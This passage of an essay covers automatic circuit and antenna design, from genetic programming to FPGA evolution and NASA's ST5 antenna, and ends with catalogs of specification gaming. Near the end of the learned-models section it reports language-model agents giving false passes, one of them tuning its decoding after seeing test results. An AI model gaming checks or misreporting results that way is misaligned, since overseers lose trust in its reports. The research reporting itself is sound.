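A rough calculation shows why random search falls behind. Suppose each part in a random filter has a 1 in 2 chance of being in a helpful position and a 1 in 10 chance of having roughly the right value, because values range over ten orders of magnitude. The odds are then 1 in 20 for each part and 1 in 160,000 for a four-part circuit. Generation 0 of the lowpass run had 640,000 circuits, so about four of them should have been passable four-part ladders. But the best circuit had one capacitor, so the true odds were worse.

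Even on these optimistic assumptions, a seven-part ladder would turn up once in 1.3 billion random circuits. The run found its 14-part ladder after about 21 million circuits. A random search of the same length would have had less than a 2% chance of producing even a seven-part ladder, and that ladder's component values would probably have been too inaccurate to meet the specification.

Hill climbing would be harder for evolution to beat. It keeps one design, tries small changes and accepts those that improve the score, so it also benefits from partial credit. On the lowpass problem, a hill climber could probably reduce the error step by step, moving from the wire to a capacitor and then to a small ladder. On the amplifier problem with equal weights, it would probably stay with the wire. Sripramong used hill climbing to improve evolved circuits locally, which doesn't test it as a replacement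 for genetic programming.

Koza's argument about the odds of assembling many parts at random doesn't apply to hill climbing, which adds them one at a time. The filter results are therefore strong evidence that selection with partial credit beats guessing, but much weaker evidence that the search needed crossover or a population of 640,000.

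## Why the chip industry did not adopt the evolved circuits

In 2005, after genetic programming had matched six recent analog patents, no chip company was using it to design topologies. McConaghy and Gielen write in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that analog engineers in industry would be very surprised to hear anyone call the automatic design of such circuits a success. The two considered the patent results remarkable as artificial intelligence, and Trent McConaghy, who had worked for a company that made analog design software, had suggested the commercial amplifier problem that Koza's group took up. He and Gielen wanted to explain why engineers had no use for the results.

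Chip companies did not adopt the evolved circuits largely because a mistake could be expensive. To manufacture a circuit, a company converts the diagram into a layout, the pattern of shapes that will become components and wires, and then into masks, which control where the factory alters the silicon. A set of masks could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the finished chip failed, the company might have to return to the circuit diagram, pay for new masks, and release its product late. A new topology raises the risk of failure because nobody has experience with it.

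Engineers had also heard claims about automatic analog design since the late 1980s. Researchers had announced dozens of techniques, but only a few had reached industrial use, and those set component sizes for a topology that a person had already drawn.

### Requirements that the scores left out

Unlike simulated transistors, manufactured ones are not exactly the size the design specifies. McConaghy and Gielen put the variation at 10–20% between chips and between production runs, and at 1–2% between components on the same chip. Human designers take advantage of the difference between those two figures.

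Their example is a standard high-speed amplifier. The simplest amplifying stage sends a transistor's current through a resistor, and its gain is proportional to the resistance. If the factory makes the resistor 20% too large, the gain is 20% too high. Designers therefore replace the resistor with a second transistor, so that the gain depends on the ratio of the two transistors' sizes. Suppose the sizes are 10 and 2, a ratio of 5. If everything on the chip comes out 20% too large, they become 12 and 2.4, and the ratio is still 5. Ideally, only the 1–2% mismatch between neighbors remains. (The two transistors are of opposite types, so in practice they don't vary in perfect step.)

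The rest of the amplifier follows the same principle. It has two mirrored halves, and its output depends on the difference between two inputs, so a disturbance that affects both halves equally mostly cancels out. Three transistors on one side set the reference currents, and current mirrors copy those currents to the rest of the circuit, because a precise current is easier to copy than to generate.

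None of this improves a score measured on one simulated circuit with perfect components. A resistor of the right value scores as well as the ratio in that simulation, so a search does not favor the ratio. The evolved near-infrared lens had the same weakness and lost its advantage over a human design under typical manufacturing errors.

Temperature, supply voltage and the load on the output also vary after the chip leaves the factory, so industrial tools simulate the circuit at a set of "corners", each a combination of such conditions, and score it by its worst result. Layout adds effects that the diagram doesn't show. For example, the material between two wires can act as a small capacitor. An experienced designer anticipates many of these effects while drawing the circuit.

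Engineers trust a topology when experts have analyzed it and factories have built it in several generations of technology, so most new topologies are variations on old ones. Preferring familiar topologies makes sense when the specification is incomplete, because an evolved circuit has met only the written requirements, and a circuit that has worked in many products has also met requirements that nobody wrote down.

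### Simulator errors and long, narrow transistors

McConaghy and Gielen write that "SPICE can lie". The circuit simulator's transistor models need hundreds of parameters and have known flaws, such as abrupt jumps where a real transistor would move smoothly between operating modes. Designers know where the models are poor and keep their transistors away from those conditions. A search runs without this knowledge, so if a model error makes a circuit look better than it is, selection will favor that circuit.

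They call a design a "cheat" if it measures well but turns out on inspection to be useless, perhaps because nobody could build it. Their example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. These carry little current and behave rather like large resistors, which probably improves the circuit's measured gain and power consumption. Limiting the ratio of width to length fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem, add the limit and run the search again, and the next run may reveal another gap in the specification.

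Programs that only choose component sizes can also exploit gaps in the score or the simulator, but they have fewer opportunities. A fixed topology keeps its mirrored halves and its current mirrors whatever sizes the program tries, so it meets some requirements that the score omits. The program can also check that each transistor operates in the mode its designer intended. An open-ended search can't make this check because nobody has assigned those modes. It can also connect components in ways for which the simulator's models may never have been tested. Searching over topologies therefore needs a more complete specification than sizing does, even though it starts with a less complete one.

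### An estimate of 152 years

An obvious response is to put the missing requirements into the score. McConaghy and Gielen estimated what that would cost if every candidate had to be simulated under realistic conditions:

| Step | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate circuits | 100 million | 100 million |
| Environmental corners | 8 per circuit | 800 million simulations |
| Random manufacturing samples | 10 per corner | 8 billion simulations |
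| Time per simulation | 1 minute | 8 billion minutes |
| Layout effects | 10 times slower | 80 billion minutes |
| Computers in parallel | 1,000 | 80 million minutes each |

The run would take 152 years, or 15 years without the layout effects. The runs on the six recent patents took about 80 hours each on 1,000 slower computers.

Some of the assumptions underestimate how long the search would take. Ten random samples are few, hard problems can require a billion candidates or more, and larger circuits could take up to 600 times longer to simulate. But the estimate also assumes that the program fully tests every circuit. If it first ran one quick simulation of each circuit and fully tested only the best 1%, the quick tests would take about 69 days and the full ones about a year and a half. However, the quick test might discard robust circuits in favor of fragile ones that do well under ideal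 conditions.

Faster computers were not a sure solution either. McConaghy and Gielen called the problem "Anti-Mooreware" because each generation of smaller transistors requires more detailed simulation. For example, modeling the electrical noise that travels through the silicon took 30 minutes on four processors, or 120 times the one minute of processor time they had assumed. They still thought better algorithms could make the search practical.

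They had more immediate success using genetic programming to write formulas that predict how an existing circuit will behave. For the amplifier described above, it produced short equations for six performance measures, all with errors below 10%. An engineer can read each equation and check it against a simulation before relying on it, so a mistake in one costs far less than a faulty chip.

### Sixteen requirements, or a library of trusted blocks

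Koza and colleagues tried to make the score more complete in their amplifier project, which used 16 scored elements and five test fixtures. They write that a commercial circuit has to work under extreme conditions, called corners, such as temperatures from −40 to 105°C, supply voltages from 90% to 110% of normal, and components at 75% or 125% of their intended values. Testing three levels of each in every combination would take 27 simulations per fixture, or 135 per candidate.

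McConaghy and Gielen credit the project with adding corners for the environment and, very roughly, for manufacturing. However, the 16 elements that Koza and colleagues list include a change of load but not temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing variation or layout.

The amplifier's core of five transistors and a resistor appeared in generation 17 of the search and lasted to the end of the run. Later generations added current sources and current mirrors that satisfied further requirements. The final circuit still exceeded the limit on supply current, because the penalty was smaller than the sum of the remaining errors. The score also did not measure whether a factory could make the parts, and the published diagram contains a current source of 13.7 picoamperes, so small that ordinary leakage on a chip could swamp it.

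This approach can still find new topologies, but the experimenters gave up their policy of withholding knowledge about circuits. They also had to do new work on weights and fixtures, with no guarantee that the 16 elements were enough.

*Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, a patent application from Solido Design Automation, explains that earlier evolutionary searches tended to "exploit missing goals", and that adding those goals one at a time is tedious and guarantees nothing. McConaghy's response, MOJITO, therefore changes the representation so that the search covers only combinations of sub-circuits that designers already trust.

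The library has atomic blocks, such as a single transistor; compound blocks, which join smaller blocks in a fixed way; and flexible blocks, which offer a choice between alternatives. The number of topologies grows quickly because the choices multiply. For example, an amplifier with four possible input stages and three possible loads has 12 versions. *Massively multi-topology sizing of analog integrated circuits* (2009) describes a first library of 30 blocks with about 3,500 topologies. Adding a family of symmetrical amplifiers raised the count to 101,904.

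MOJITO also restores the check on how each transistor operates. It searches over currents and voltages instead of transistor widths, then uses a table of 350,000 simulated points to convert them into widths. This lets it reject a transistor in the wrong mode before simulating the circuit. It outputs a set of circuits that make different compromises between the goals, so no one has to weight the goals against each other.

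*Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) describes the results as "trustworthy by construction" and the search as orders of magnitude faster than open-ended ones. "By construction" is a little strong, since a new combination of trusted blocks has no manufacturing record of its own, though every block is familiar. *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* extends the method to manufacturing variation. The extended method searches at several levels of strictness at once, with different numbers of corners, and one run returned 78,643 designs.

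MOJITO's drawback is that it can't produce a structure outside its library or a circuit for a job that designers have never tackled. *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2007) relaxed this restriction by allowing new structures and tracking them explicitly, so that an engineer can see what is unfamiliar. When the basic version produces a circuit that resembles a human design, the resemblance isn't evidence that the search converged on human solutions, because it can only represent circuits built from known structures.

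In *Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms* (2024), Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes still judged automatic topology design too immature for the industry's software, almost two decades after the 2005 assessment. Their algorithm built a 40-decibel amplifier from individual components. They left out random manufacturing variation and layout because the simulations would have taken too long.

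### Analog circuits from learned models

Newer systems learn from example circuits, so they spend less computation on nonsensical designs. *LaMAGIC2* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to turn a specification directly into a topology, and reports a success rate 34% higher than an earlier method's under a tight tolerance. *EXPLORE* (2026) combines a language model with a simulator-guided search.

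Validity has also been a problem for these systems. According to *AnalogToBi* (2026), the generator in *AnalogGenie* (2025) relied on expert designers to judge its circuits during training. AnalogToBi instead uses grammar rules to keep the generated connections legal. *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026) restricts language-model agents to expert templates, much as MOJITO restricted its search to trusted blocks.

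Many more candidate circuits work when the search uses learned knowledge. *From Generation to Discovery* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible circuits. In three runs, the model generated 2,432 amplifier topologies, of which 1,277 passed simulation. When the researchers replaced the model's changes with random mutations, none of the resulting circuits was good enough for the simulator to score.

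Passing a simulation is still a long way from being a usable circuit. Jayasuriya, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Seeker*, added a language model that decides what the search should do next, such as repairing a circuit or steering away from repeated faults. They then put the surviving amplifiers through tests whose results never reached the search, and compared two language models in the controlling role:

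| Amplifier designs | With GPT-5-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the search | 99 | 106 |
| Still worked after fresh sizing | 54 | 63 |
| Passed seven supply and temperature conditions | 40 | 42 |
| Also passed checks on wiring and bias | 18 | 6 |

The larger model did better at every stage except the last. In most of its rejected designs, either the transistor bodies were tied to ground instead of the negative supply or the inputs were connected to the wrong terminals. With only three runs each, the difference between the models could be partly luck, but the rejected designs clearly show that a circuit can score well in simulation and still fail an engineer's inspection.

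Even the accepted circuits would need more work before they could become products. Among the ten that Jayasuriya and colleagues describe in detail, the highest gain is 37.9 decibels, and each fails at least three of the seven conditions unless someone readjusts its bias voltages. The tests did not cover layout or random mismatch, and nobody fabricated the circuits.

The same researchers also searched for power converters and examined four that were absent from the training data. Two were electrically equivalent to a known step-down converter with three inductors in parallel, so the search had reinvented a human design, though comparing the diagrams would not reveal this. Another had a new current path, which raised efficiency to 98.96%, from 31.2% in the nearest training example. The standard textbook converter reached 99.37% in the same simulations.

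*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) went further toward a manufacturable chip. Language-model agents designed an analog-to-digital converter from its specification, including the layout, and simulated it with the layout's effects. In all three versions of the experiment, the first simulation after layout showed a loss of 8 to 13 decibels in signal quality, meaning that noise and distortion were 6 to 20 times stronger relative to the signal. In one design, a difference in capacitance of half a femtofarad between two wires, far too small to appear in a circuit diagram, disturbed the converter's decisions.

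The agents tracked down many of these faults by experiment, and two of the three designs met the specification. The best one started from a human design for an older chip, took 18.9 hours, needed no extra help, and was 1.6 to 2.8 times smaller than the others.

But agents also reported false passes. In one case, the software that measured the layout misclassified some of its capacitance, which raised the result from 57.67 decibels to 66.99, above the required 60. In another, an agent chose the settings for decoding the output after seeing the test results, which a real chip could not do without calibration. A separate supervising agent rejected that result. Yoshioka concludes that agents are faithful to the checks they receive but "do not optimize what the checks do not see". The design was never fabricated, and the checks excluded random mismatch, the first of the omitted requirements from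 2005.

Measurement errors also occur outside agents' work. *Analog-DB* (2026), a database of analog circuits, reports a flaw in its own measurements of six high-gain amplifiers. Nobody could have spotted the flaw from the recorded values.

### Radio-frequency designs that engineers built

Search has gone much further with radio-frequency chips, where fabrication of the designs it produces is now fairly common. Many of these designs are passive metal structures that steer signals into and out of an amplifier. The designer divides a small area into a grid, and a program selects which tiles to fill with metal, producing a pattern that looks rather like a QR code.

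*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, used a learned model for such structures. The trade publication All About Circuits reports that the team fabricated and tested several, including a broadband amplifier. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, by Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025), followed with power amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a receiving amplifier in which each stage looks wrong by textbook standards.

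Other groups have built evolved structures from separate parts or on circuit boards. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) combines a neural network with a genetic algorithm and reports a measured output of about 25 watts from a fabricated amplifier. The method closest to Koza's is probably the one in the University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026), which evolves both the topology and the values of the networks around a transistor, then converts them into manufacturable layouts. The team built and measured a 10-watt amplifier. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes two fabricated filters, one of which replaces a conventional design whose gaps were too narrow to manufacture.

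The nature of the problem may explain much of this progress. A metal pattern's layout is its design, so no later step introduces unexpected effects. An electromagnetic simulation can predict the pattern's behavior accurately, and the pattern contains no transistors that could be mismatched. The specification has fewer gaps than one for an analog amplifier, and the search can use shapes that no engineer would draw.

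These structures are still difficult to trust. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, observe that when one misses its target, engineers have no established way to find out why. They gave 22 layouts to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which traced the connections correctly in all of them. It interpreted one pattern from a genetic algorithm as a lowpass ladder followed by an inductor to ground, which would make it a distant relative of Campbell's filter. That interpretation is uncertain, since the model put the design frequency at 55 GHz when it was 40 GHz.

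The model was more useful for repairs. Zhou and Sengupta gave it seven designs that had failed their specifications and allowed it at most five simulations and 12 changed tiles for each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification, according to a full electromagnetic simulation of each repaired layout.

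## Evolved designs tested on physical hardware

Engineers built the radio-frequency designs described above after a program had predicted how they would perform. Instead of relying on predictions, a search can build and measure every candidate. This is practical on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbors, so loading new bits turns the chip into a different circuit.

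Testing on physical hardware removes the risk that a flawed transistor model will reward a useless design. But the particular chip, the room and that day's temperature can then influence the score. Koza's simulated circuits also had narrow test conditions (the simulator kept them at 27°C). However, a simulated device can interact with its surroundings only in ways the experimenter has written in, as Bird and Layzell argue in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. A physical circuit can respond to anything that reaches it, so the whole laboratory becomes part of the specification.

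### Telling two tones apart

The first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA was a tone discriminator. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex sought a circuit that would distinguish 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He gave the search a 10-by-10 corner of a chip with 64 by 64 cells, and 1,800 bits described everything in that corner that could vary.

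Telling the two tones apart is trivial with a clock or a capacitor to time the waves, but the circuit had neither, and many people thought it couldn't be done without them. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long.

To score a circuit, the apparatus played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

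F = |k₁·S₁ − k₂·S₂| / 10

where S₁ is the total for the five 1 kHz bursts and S₂ the total for the five 10 kHz bursts. Because of the absolute value, either tone could be the one that produced 5 volts. (The best circuits did swap the two late in the run.) The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, and Thompson chose them so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. With both set to 1, the measuring equipment treated the two tones slightly differently, which gave wires a small positive score, and the search could not get past them. Koza's group had a similar problem with wires in its amplifier runs.

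Partial credit mattered here too. In his earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0.

The run had a population of 50 and lasted 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at five seconds per test. At that speed, the 21 million candidates in Koza's lowpass run would have taken more than three years. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

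### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells did anything. About half had no wired path to the output. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant value, and kept the change if the score didn't drop. Some effects were too small for the program to detect individually but added up, so Thompson looked for them by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

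Only 32 cells affected the circuit's behavior, including a few with no path to the output. Holding most of these unconnected cells at a constant value caused only stray pulses or a short delay. But doing this to one of them, which also had two working signals routed through it, degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

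Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained part of this. The unconnected cells were on or next to timing-critical signal paths, and probably adjusted the delays slightly. The timing mechanism was stranger. While the input was high, all activity in the circuit stopped within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflected how long it had been high. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips would do this. The best guess was that some stray capacitance on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but Thompson and Layzell could not confirm it.

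A circuit that depends on an unidentified property of one piece of silicon might be expected to fail anywhere else. Thompson tested this by warming the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, and loading the circuit into a different part of the chip:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| About 26 to 36°C, the range during evolution | No errors |
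| 43.0°C | Output briefly drops to 0 volts at times during the 10 kHz tone |
| 23.5°C | Output briefly rises to 5 volts at times during the 1 kHz tone |
| Different 10-by-10 region of the same chip | Best circuit scores about 7% lower; another member of the population is within 0.1% of perfect |
| Same new region after 100 more generations | Perfect performance restored |

The circuit is less fragile than its reputation might suggest. Even for tones it had never been exposed to, it gave a steady output above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. Temperature shifted those limits, as expected of a circuit that measures time using only its own components.

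Calling this circuit an exploit would be harsh, because Thompson wanted to find out what a search could do with unrestricted use of the silicon, and the circuit performed the scored task under the test conditions. A manufacturer, though, would need it to work on every chip of the same model and at ordinary temperatures, a requirement the experiment omitted.

### Several chips at different temperatures

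As a remedy, Thompson proposed making the test conditions as varied as the conditions of use. The 1996 plan was to score each candidate on about 10 chips from separate production batches, held at different temperatures and run at a range of supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search.

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tested evolving circuits on five chips, using an apparatus called the Evolvatron. The conditions to vary included temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing differences, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. Starting from the last generation of the original run, the search achieved a degree of robustness in four out of five cases. It needed only a score that fell when the circuit failed on any of the chips, not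 a theory of why the original circuit was sensitive.

A follow-up paper, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000), again varied the test conditions but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behavior exactly, although nothing in the set-up had required it to behave digitally. The circuit therefore no longer depended on unidentified properties of the silicon.

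A plausible explanation is that scoring designs across many chips favors those that use what the chips have in common. Two chips of the same model differ in their stray capacitances and exact delays, but the manufacturer guarantees that both will behave as digital logic within the rated conditions. Human engineers restrict themselves to digital logic for the same reason. The clock complicates this explanation because it also gave the circuit a reliable way to measure time, which the 1996 circuit lacked. The circuit also matched human practice only partly, since it was full of transient signals.

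Adrian Stoica and colleagues found that transistor circuits evolved on real chips often failed in simulation, the reverse of the usual problem. They responded by testing some members of each generation on hardware and others in the simulator. A design that relies on a quirk of either one then tends to be outcompeted when it or its descendants are tested in the other.

### The experiment on modern chips

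This line of research nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the type of chip Thompson used. The experiments had depended on that chip's published configuration format, and manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret. By 2015, engineers had worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, for reasons unrelated to this research.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested whether individual chips still differ. They loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Then they evolved an oscillator to produce a set number of pulses per second. On two other chips it produced nothing, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until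 the output dropped to 0 volts. The output recovered when the chip cooled.

Their evolved oscillator was also irregular on its own chip. Its output was a high voltage interrupted by dips at uneven intervals, and the frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz. The score was

F = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the target and n is the number of pulses counted in one second. Whitley and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the short test and properties of the chip. But the formula would also allow it, because 1,000 unevenly spaced pulses give the same count as 1,000 regular ones.

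The following year, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) evolved a working tone discriminator on the same family of chips. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, they report testing more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier approaches. At that speed, testing each candidate under many conditions would take much less time.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

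Layzell also evolved circuits from separate transistors, on a board he called the evolvable motherboard. Its grid of electronic switches could connect the components in any combination, and a computer could set up a new circuit in less than a millisecond. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator that used up to 10 transistors and no capacitors, which are expensive to provide at low frequencies.

Oscillation needs precise operating conditions that random transistor circuits almost never meet. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, preliminary runs had nothing to build on. He therefore gave partial credit for any output signal, even noise. As Bird and Layzell describe it in their 2002 paper, the score was

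F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

if the frequency f was above 60 Hz, and just a otherwise. Here a is the amplitude of the output and k is a constant. The values f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, so their ratio rewards a steady frequency. The 60 Hz limit prevented circuits from scoring well by picking up the hum of the British mains supply, which is at 50 Hz. Layzell had thus anticipated one kind of interference.

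Half of the 20 runs succeeded, producing circuits that oscillated within 1% of the 25 kHz target with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They produced weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency.

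When someone brought a hand near many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved away or touched ground. This meant the circuits had an extremely sensitive input. Bird and Layzell traced this input to the copper tracks on the circuit board, which were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms and could therefore act as an aerial. They concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that these signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

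This explanation fits the evidence, but it is an inference. The paper describes no test in which anyone switched the computers off. For two other circuits, the researchers did something closer to that:

- An earlier circuit stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe it. The oscilloscope had provided a path to ground through 10 million ohms. When Layzell added an equivalent resistor to a simulation, the simulated circuit worked.
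- Some oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They would start again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order, so they probably depended on leftover electric charge.

Even the successful oscillators were hard to reproduce. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

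For anyone who wants an oscillator, the radio is clearly an exploit. It required two gaps. The reward for amplitude favored sensitive amplifiers, and the laboratory contained signals for them to amplify. The reward couldn't be removed entirely, because the search needed it to get started. Withdrawing it once a circuit had begun to oscillate might have helped, as might moving the board to another room between tests.

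Bird and Layzell valued the radio because it had acquired a sense that nobody had designed. They knew of only one earlier example, an electrochemical device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask had spent about half a day training it to distinguish tones of 50 and 100 Hz. The openness to the surroundings that spoiled the oscillator is an advantage if the aim is to discover new kinds of sensor.

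### The antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites

Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission with three small satellites that measured the Earth's magnetic field. Lohn, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, noted in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that a number of algorithms had come up with designs other inventors had patented. The ST5 antenna, by contrast, was a few centimeters of wire bent at odd angles into a shape no engineer would have drawn.

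The mission required an antenna that transmitted at 8.47 GHz and received at 7.21 GHz, weighed less than 165 grams, and fit in a space about 15 centimeters wide and high. The antenna had to reflect less than 1% of the power at the transmitting frequency and less than 4% at the receiving frequency. In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, it had to radiate at least as strongly as an antenna that spreads its power evenly in all directions.

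Unlike Thompson and Layzell, the team scored its candidates in a standard simulator for wire antennas, then built and measured the best ones. At first, each candidate had four identical arms spaced a quarter turn apart. The mission then changed to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also needed some signal within 40 degrees of its axis. Four identical arms fed from one point can't provide a signal straight overhead, because the signals from opposite arms cancel. The team therefore switched to a single arm. It also ruled out branching wires, because the earlier branched antennas had been difficult to build accurately. Producing the new antenna took less than a month.

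A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for ST5, with four wires wound in a helix. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team compared pairs of them on a mock-up of the satellite:

| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

Efficiency here is the share of power that the antennas radiate instead of losing as heat. Two evolved antennas would radiate about two and a half times as much power as two conventional ones from the same transmitter. The evolved antenna also didn't need the extra circuit that feeds the helix's wires in the right sequence, and it took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one. The comparison is with a single contractor's design, so it doesn't rule out a better design by another engineer.

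The mock-up tests are an important difference from the other two cases. A satellite's body changes how an antenna on it radiates, so the mock-up included a condition of actual use. It was also independent of the simulator used in the search, so a design that scored well through a simulator error would probably have failed on it. Thompson's circuit was scored on a single region of one chip, and Layzell's were scored in the same room as the equipment that some of them depended on. In both experiments, the researchers found the problems as soon as they changed the conditions or measured the output differently.

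The antenna was also easier to copy. Its behavior depends mainly on the shape of the wire, which a workshop can reproduce and a simulator can represent. At 8.47 GHz the wavelength is 35 millimeters, so a 0.1-millimeter error in a bend is 0.3% of a wavelength. The same error in the evolved near-infrared lens would be about a hundred wavelengths. The tone discriminator depended on differences within the silicon that nobody could measure or reproduce.

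The three satellites launched on March 22, 2006, with evolved antennas on board, the first computer-evolved hardware to fly in space.

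## The catalogs of specification gaming

The two main catalogs of unexpected results from search and learning systems classify Thompson's tone discriminator in opposite ways, both defensible. Lehman and colleagues put it among valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind counts it as specification gaming in the list she maintains.

### How the catalogs came about

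Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who run evolution on computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Those whose submissions were chosen became co-authors.

The paper sorts its stories into four categories. Two cover exploits: misspecified fitness functions, and "unintended debugging", in which a search finds a bug in a simulator or a piece of hardware. The other two cover solutions that exceeded expectations and results that converged with biology. These two are less notorious, but they account for 16 of the 27 headings under which the stories appear.

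Some of those stories bear on whether a search arrives at human designs. Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. Bentley wrote a program that scored assemblies of blocks on whether they had a flat top, stayed upright under a load, and were light enough to carry. It produced the classic four-legged table, but also one with a small, heavy base and one with a weight hidden inside a flat base. One of the evolved tables was still in use nearly two decades after it was built. In simulations by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft robots evolved opposing groups of muscles, like the biceps and triceps, and stiff, bone-like material to support long limbs.

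Krakovna started the list in April 2018 by merging several existing ones, including the examples from Lehman's group, and took new submissions through a web form. An entry had to be a clear hack, not just a surprising or mediocre solution. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over.

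The list started with 30 examples and had around 60 by April 2020. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* saved in April 2024 has 62, none newer than 2021, though the live list may be longer. About 25 of the 62 come from evolutionary search or artificial life. Most of the rest come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The list credits 14 entries to Lehman and colleagues, and at least three others appear in both catalogs, so the two catalogs are not independent evidence. Only two of the 62 are circuits (Thompson's circuit and Layzell's accidental radio), and none is a lens.

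Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. This helps explain why one circuit could be given two labels.

*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including both Lehman and Krakovna, came out in August 2026. It collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. It focuses on surprises that came up during research on something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a system will misbehave.

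### Creatures that fell over

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored movement on land by a creature's average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

The failure was in the measure, and some rough arithmetic shows how generous it was to towers. Suppose the speed is that of the creature's center. A tower of height h that topples over moves its center sideways by about h/2, so over ten seconds

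average speed = (h/2) / 10 = h/20

A 20-meter tower would average 1 meter per second, a slow walking pace, without using any muscles. Each increase in height raised the score a little, but early progress toward walking earned very little because a leg is of little use until it moves in time with the rest of the body.

Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began, and Lehman and colleagues report no later exploit of that measure. Creatures in the swimming and jumping runs exploited the simulator by twitching and by knocking body parts together, and those faults needed patches too. The same strategy of falling over appeared in a 2018 experiment by David Ha, which is on Krakovna's list. A reinforcement learning agent that could alter its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward onto its goal.

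### A brake with no force

In 1997, Robert Feldt searched for software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Controllers scored higher for putting less stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

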